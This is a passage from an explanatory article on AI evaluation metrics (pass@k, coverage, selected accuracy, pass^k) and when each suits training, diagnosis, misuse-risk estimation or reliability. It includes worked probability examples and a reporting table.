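| Model's success rate on a problem | At least one of 8 correct | All 8 correct | Group is useful for training |
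|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | under 0.01% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% | under 0.01% | 57% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 43% | 57% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 92% | 7.7% |

Coverage finds the problems that are too hard to learn from, but it doesn't find the ones that are too easy.

The value of k should also match the number of attempts in training. A model that solves a problem 0.4% of the time has a 3% chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts. If training returns to the problem 32 times, the model makes 256 attempts and has a 64% chance of at least one success, assuming its success rate doesn't change.

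Cai and colleagues sort problems this way in their curriculum method. They repeated the sampling with three random seeds and used the average position of the first correct answer to divide the problems into five levels, from those solved on the first attempt to those not solved in 256 attempts. When most problems fell into the hardest level, they added easier ones to the training set, because training on the hardest alone would have produced mostly useless groups.

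Coverage is much less useful for predicting how much training will raise a model's score. In Yue and colleagues' Omni-MATH experiment, the trained model's pass@1 stayed far below the base model's coverage at 256 attempts. The curriculum results are also inconclusive, because the teacher model's solutions could account for much of the improvement.

Guessing is a problem here too, because training can reward lucky answers. A four-option question can look suitable for training even if the model can't work out the answer, since most groups of eight random guesses include a correct one.

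### Finding out what to improve

Developers can use coverage to decide whether to work on generating better answers or on selecting among them. In Brown and colleagues' MATH experiment, nearly every problem that selection missed had a correct answer in the pool, so selection was the obvious thing to improve. With GPT-5.4 nano on SWE-bench Verified, most failures had no correct patch in the pool, so the patches themselves needed to improve.

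Sunkaraneni and colleagues call a large gap "an opportunity for amplification, not a guarantee". Weak tests and lucky guesses can also widen the gap, and no selection rule should be expected to recover the part they add.

When the gap is small and coverage is still rising with k, more samples may be enough. If coverage has levelled off, the remaining problems may be ones the model has practically no chance of solving, which Sunkaraneni and colleagues call blind spots. More samples won't help with those.

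Trying several selection rules before replacing the model can save a lot of money. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the model GLM-5 solved 66% of programming problems with one attempt. Writing two programs and keeping the one that passed more public examples raised this to 81%. Writing three and having GLM-5 choose lowered it to 55%, at nearly twice the cost of the two-program method. A developer who had tried only the last method might have concluded that extra samples were useless for this model.

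### Estimating what a misuser could do

AI developers and government institutes test whether models could help people do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer systems. An attacker can usually tell quickly whether an attempt to break in has worked, so pass@1 can make the model look much safer than it is. If a model succeeds once in 200 attempts, its pass@1 is 0.5%, but somebody who can make 100 attempts has a 39% chance of success.

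Evaluators should therefore estimate coverage at the number of attempts a misuser could make, which may be far more than they can make themselves. Suppose they run a task 100 times and never see a success. A model that succeeds on 3% of attempts would give this result about 5% of the time, so they can't comfortably rule out a 3% success rate. At that rate, a misuser with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

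To show with 95% confidence that the misuser's chance of success is below 5%, the evaluators would need about 58 times as many attempts as the misuser has, and every attempt would have to fail. For a misuser with 100 attempts, that is nearly 6,000 runs of a single task. In practice, evaluators will often learn more from how far the failed attempts got.

Coverage overstates the danger when failed attempts get the misuser caught. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to detection with probability d, which ends the campaign. Even with no other limit on attempts, the chance of succeeding before detection is

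p / (p + (1 − p)·d).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a 5% risk of detection after each failure reduces the chance of eventual success from near certainty to 17%. Coverage can also understate the harm, since a failed attack may itself do damage.

This reasoning doesn't hold where success is hard to observe. A laboratory procedure may fail after weeks of work without showing which instruction was wrong, and every attempt uses up materials. A misuser who can't tell good instructions from bad gets little from a correct set somewhere among a hundred. Selected accuracy is then the better estimate, measured using whatever judgement and equipment the misuser has, over the few attempts they could carry out.

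When a task has several steps, the chance of success can depend heavily on whether each step can be checked separately. Suppose a task has five steps and the model gets each right 20% of the time. Someone who can check every step, and try each one up to ten times, completes the task 57% of the time. Someone who can check only the final result, and makes ten complete attempts, succeeds about 0.3% of the time. Both have the same model and the same limit of fifty steps, so an evaluation that doesn't describe how a misuser would check the work can be wrong about their chance of success by a factor of more than a hundred.

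### When every attempt counts

An agent that sends emails, moves money or changes files can't always undo a bad attempt. Yang and colleagues faced this problem in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, where the agent's actions changed the accounts it was working in. They therefore had the agent draft several plans, choose one, and carry out only that one. They treat coverage as undefined for these tasks because nobody can say whether the other plans would have worked. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, choosing among four plans raised the success rate only from 48.7% to 50.6%.

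For repeated work of this kind, pass^k is more informative than coverage. If a model is right 97% of the time, independently on each attempt, it gets four in a row right 89% of the time, ten in a row 74%, and a hundred in a row 5%.

Two models with the same pass@1 can differ completely in this respect.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 80% of tasks, always wrong on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |
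| Right 80% of the time on every task | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |

The second model has higher coverage, so it would suit someone who can check its work and try again. The first is better for unattended work if someone finds out which tasks it can do and gives it only those.

An evaluator can estimate pass^k from a saved pool, as with coverage. If c of n samples are correct, the fraction of k-sample sets that are all correct is C(c, k) / C(n, k). With six correct samples out of eight, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four are all correct, so pass^4 is 21%. Coverage at k = 4 is 100%, because only two samples are wrong and every set of four therefore includes a correct one.

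*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark released in November, applied this to questions that most people find easy. One example shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The benchmark's 544 prompts are grouped into families of four closely related ones. Its strictest measure, family pass^4, requires a model to succeed consistently across repeated runs and across the prompts in a family.

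The five best models scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4. Their family pass^4 scores averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. In a wider group of twelve, every model scored at least 98.5% on family pass@4, but family pass^4 scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A buyer who looked only at coverage would have seen almost no difference between models that differ greatly in reliability.

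These scores are not typical of easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five well-known models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They began with failures that users had shared on social media and looked for mistakes that would seem absurd to people. The benchmark therefore shows that the best models still make such mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user will see one.

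Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception. Letting the models reason for longer on each attempt helped much less with these than with text and symbols, so it won't necessarily make a model reliable.

### Which measure to report

The example sentences below use results from real experiments, except those for training and misuse, where the figures are invented.

| Purpose | Measure | Example of how to report it |
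|---|---|---|
| Giving a user one answer | Selected accuracy, or pass@1 if the system makes one attempt | "Using model judges to choose among eight patches, the system fixed 76.4% of the issues, at $1.25 per issue." |
| Solving problems that have an exact, cheap check | Share solved within a budget, with average cost including failures | "The system proved 598 of 672 statements in Lean, at an estimated $1.08 per problem, counting the failures." |
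| Making discoveries | Number found, number tried and total cost | "Over all attempts at 68 open conjectures, the model resolved five, for more than $220,000 in computing." |
| Supplying candidates for experts to check | Share of the checked candidates that were correct, with the time spent checking | "Experts marked 200 candidate solutions right or wrong, and 13 correctly solved the intended problem." |
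| Comparing what two models can solve at all | Coverage at the same k, with a check for guessing | "Within 256 attempts, the base model solved 69.1% of the problems and the trained model 63.9%." |
| Choosing problems for reinforcement learning | pass@k − pass^k, with k equal to the group size | "On these problems, 60% of groups of eight attempts contain both right and wrong answers." |
| Deciding what to improve | Coverage and selected accuracy on the same pool | "Of 118 failures, 105 had no correct patch in the pool, and the judges passed over a correct one in the other 13." |
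| Estimating danger from misuse | Coverage within the misuser's budget, with their way of checking | "Somebody who could make 100 undetected attempts, and see at once which ones worked, would succeed on 40% of the tasks." |
| Relying on every answer | pass^k | "The five best models averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, although all of them reached 100% on family pass@4." |
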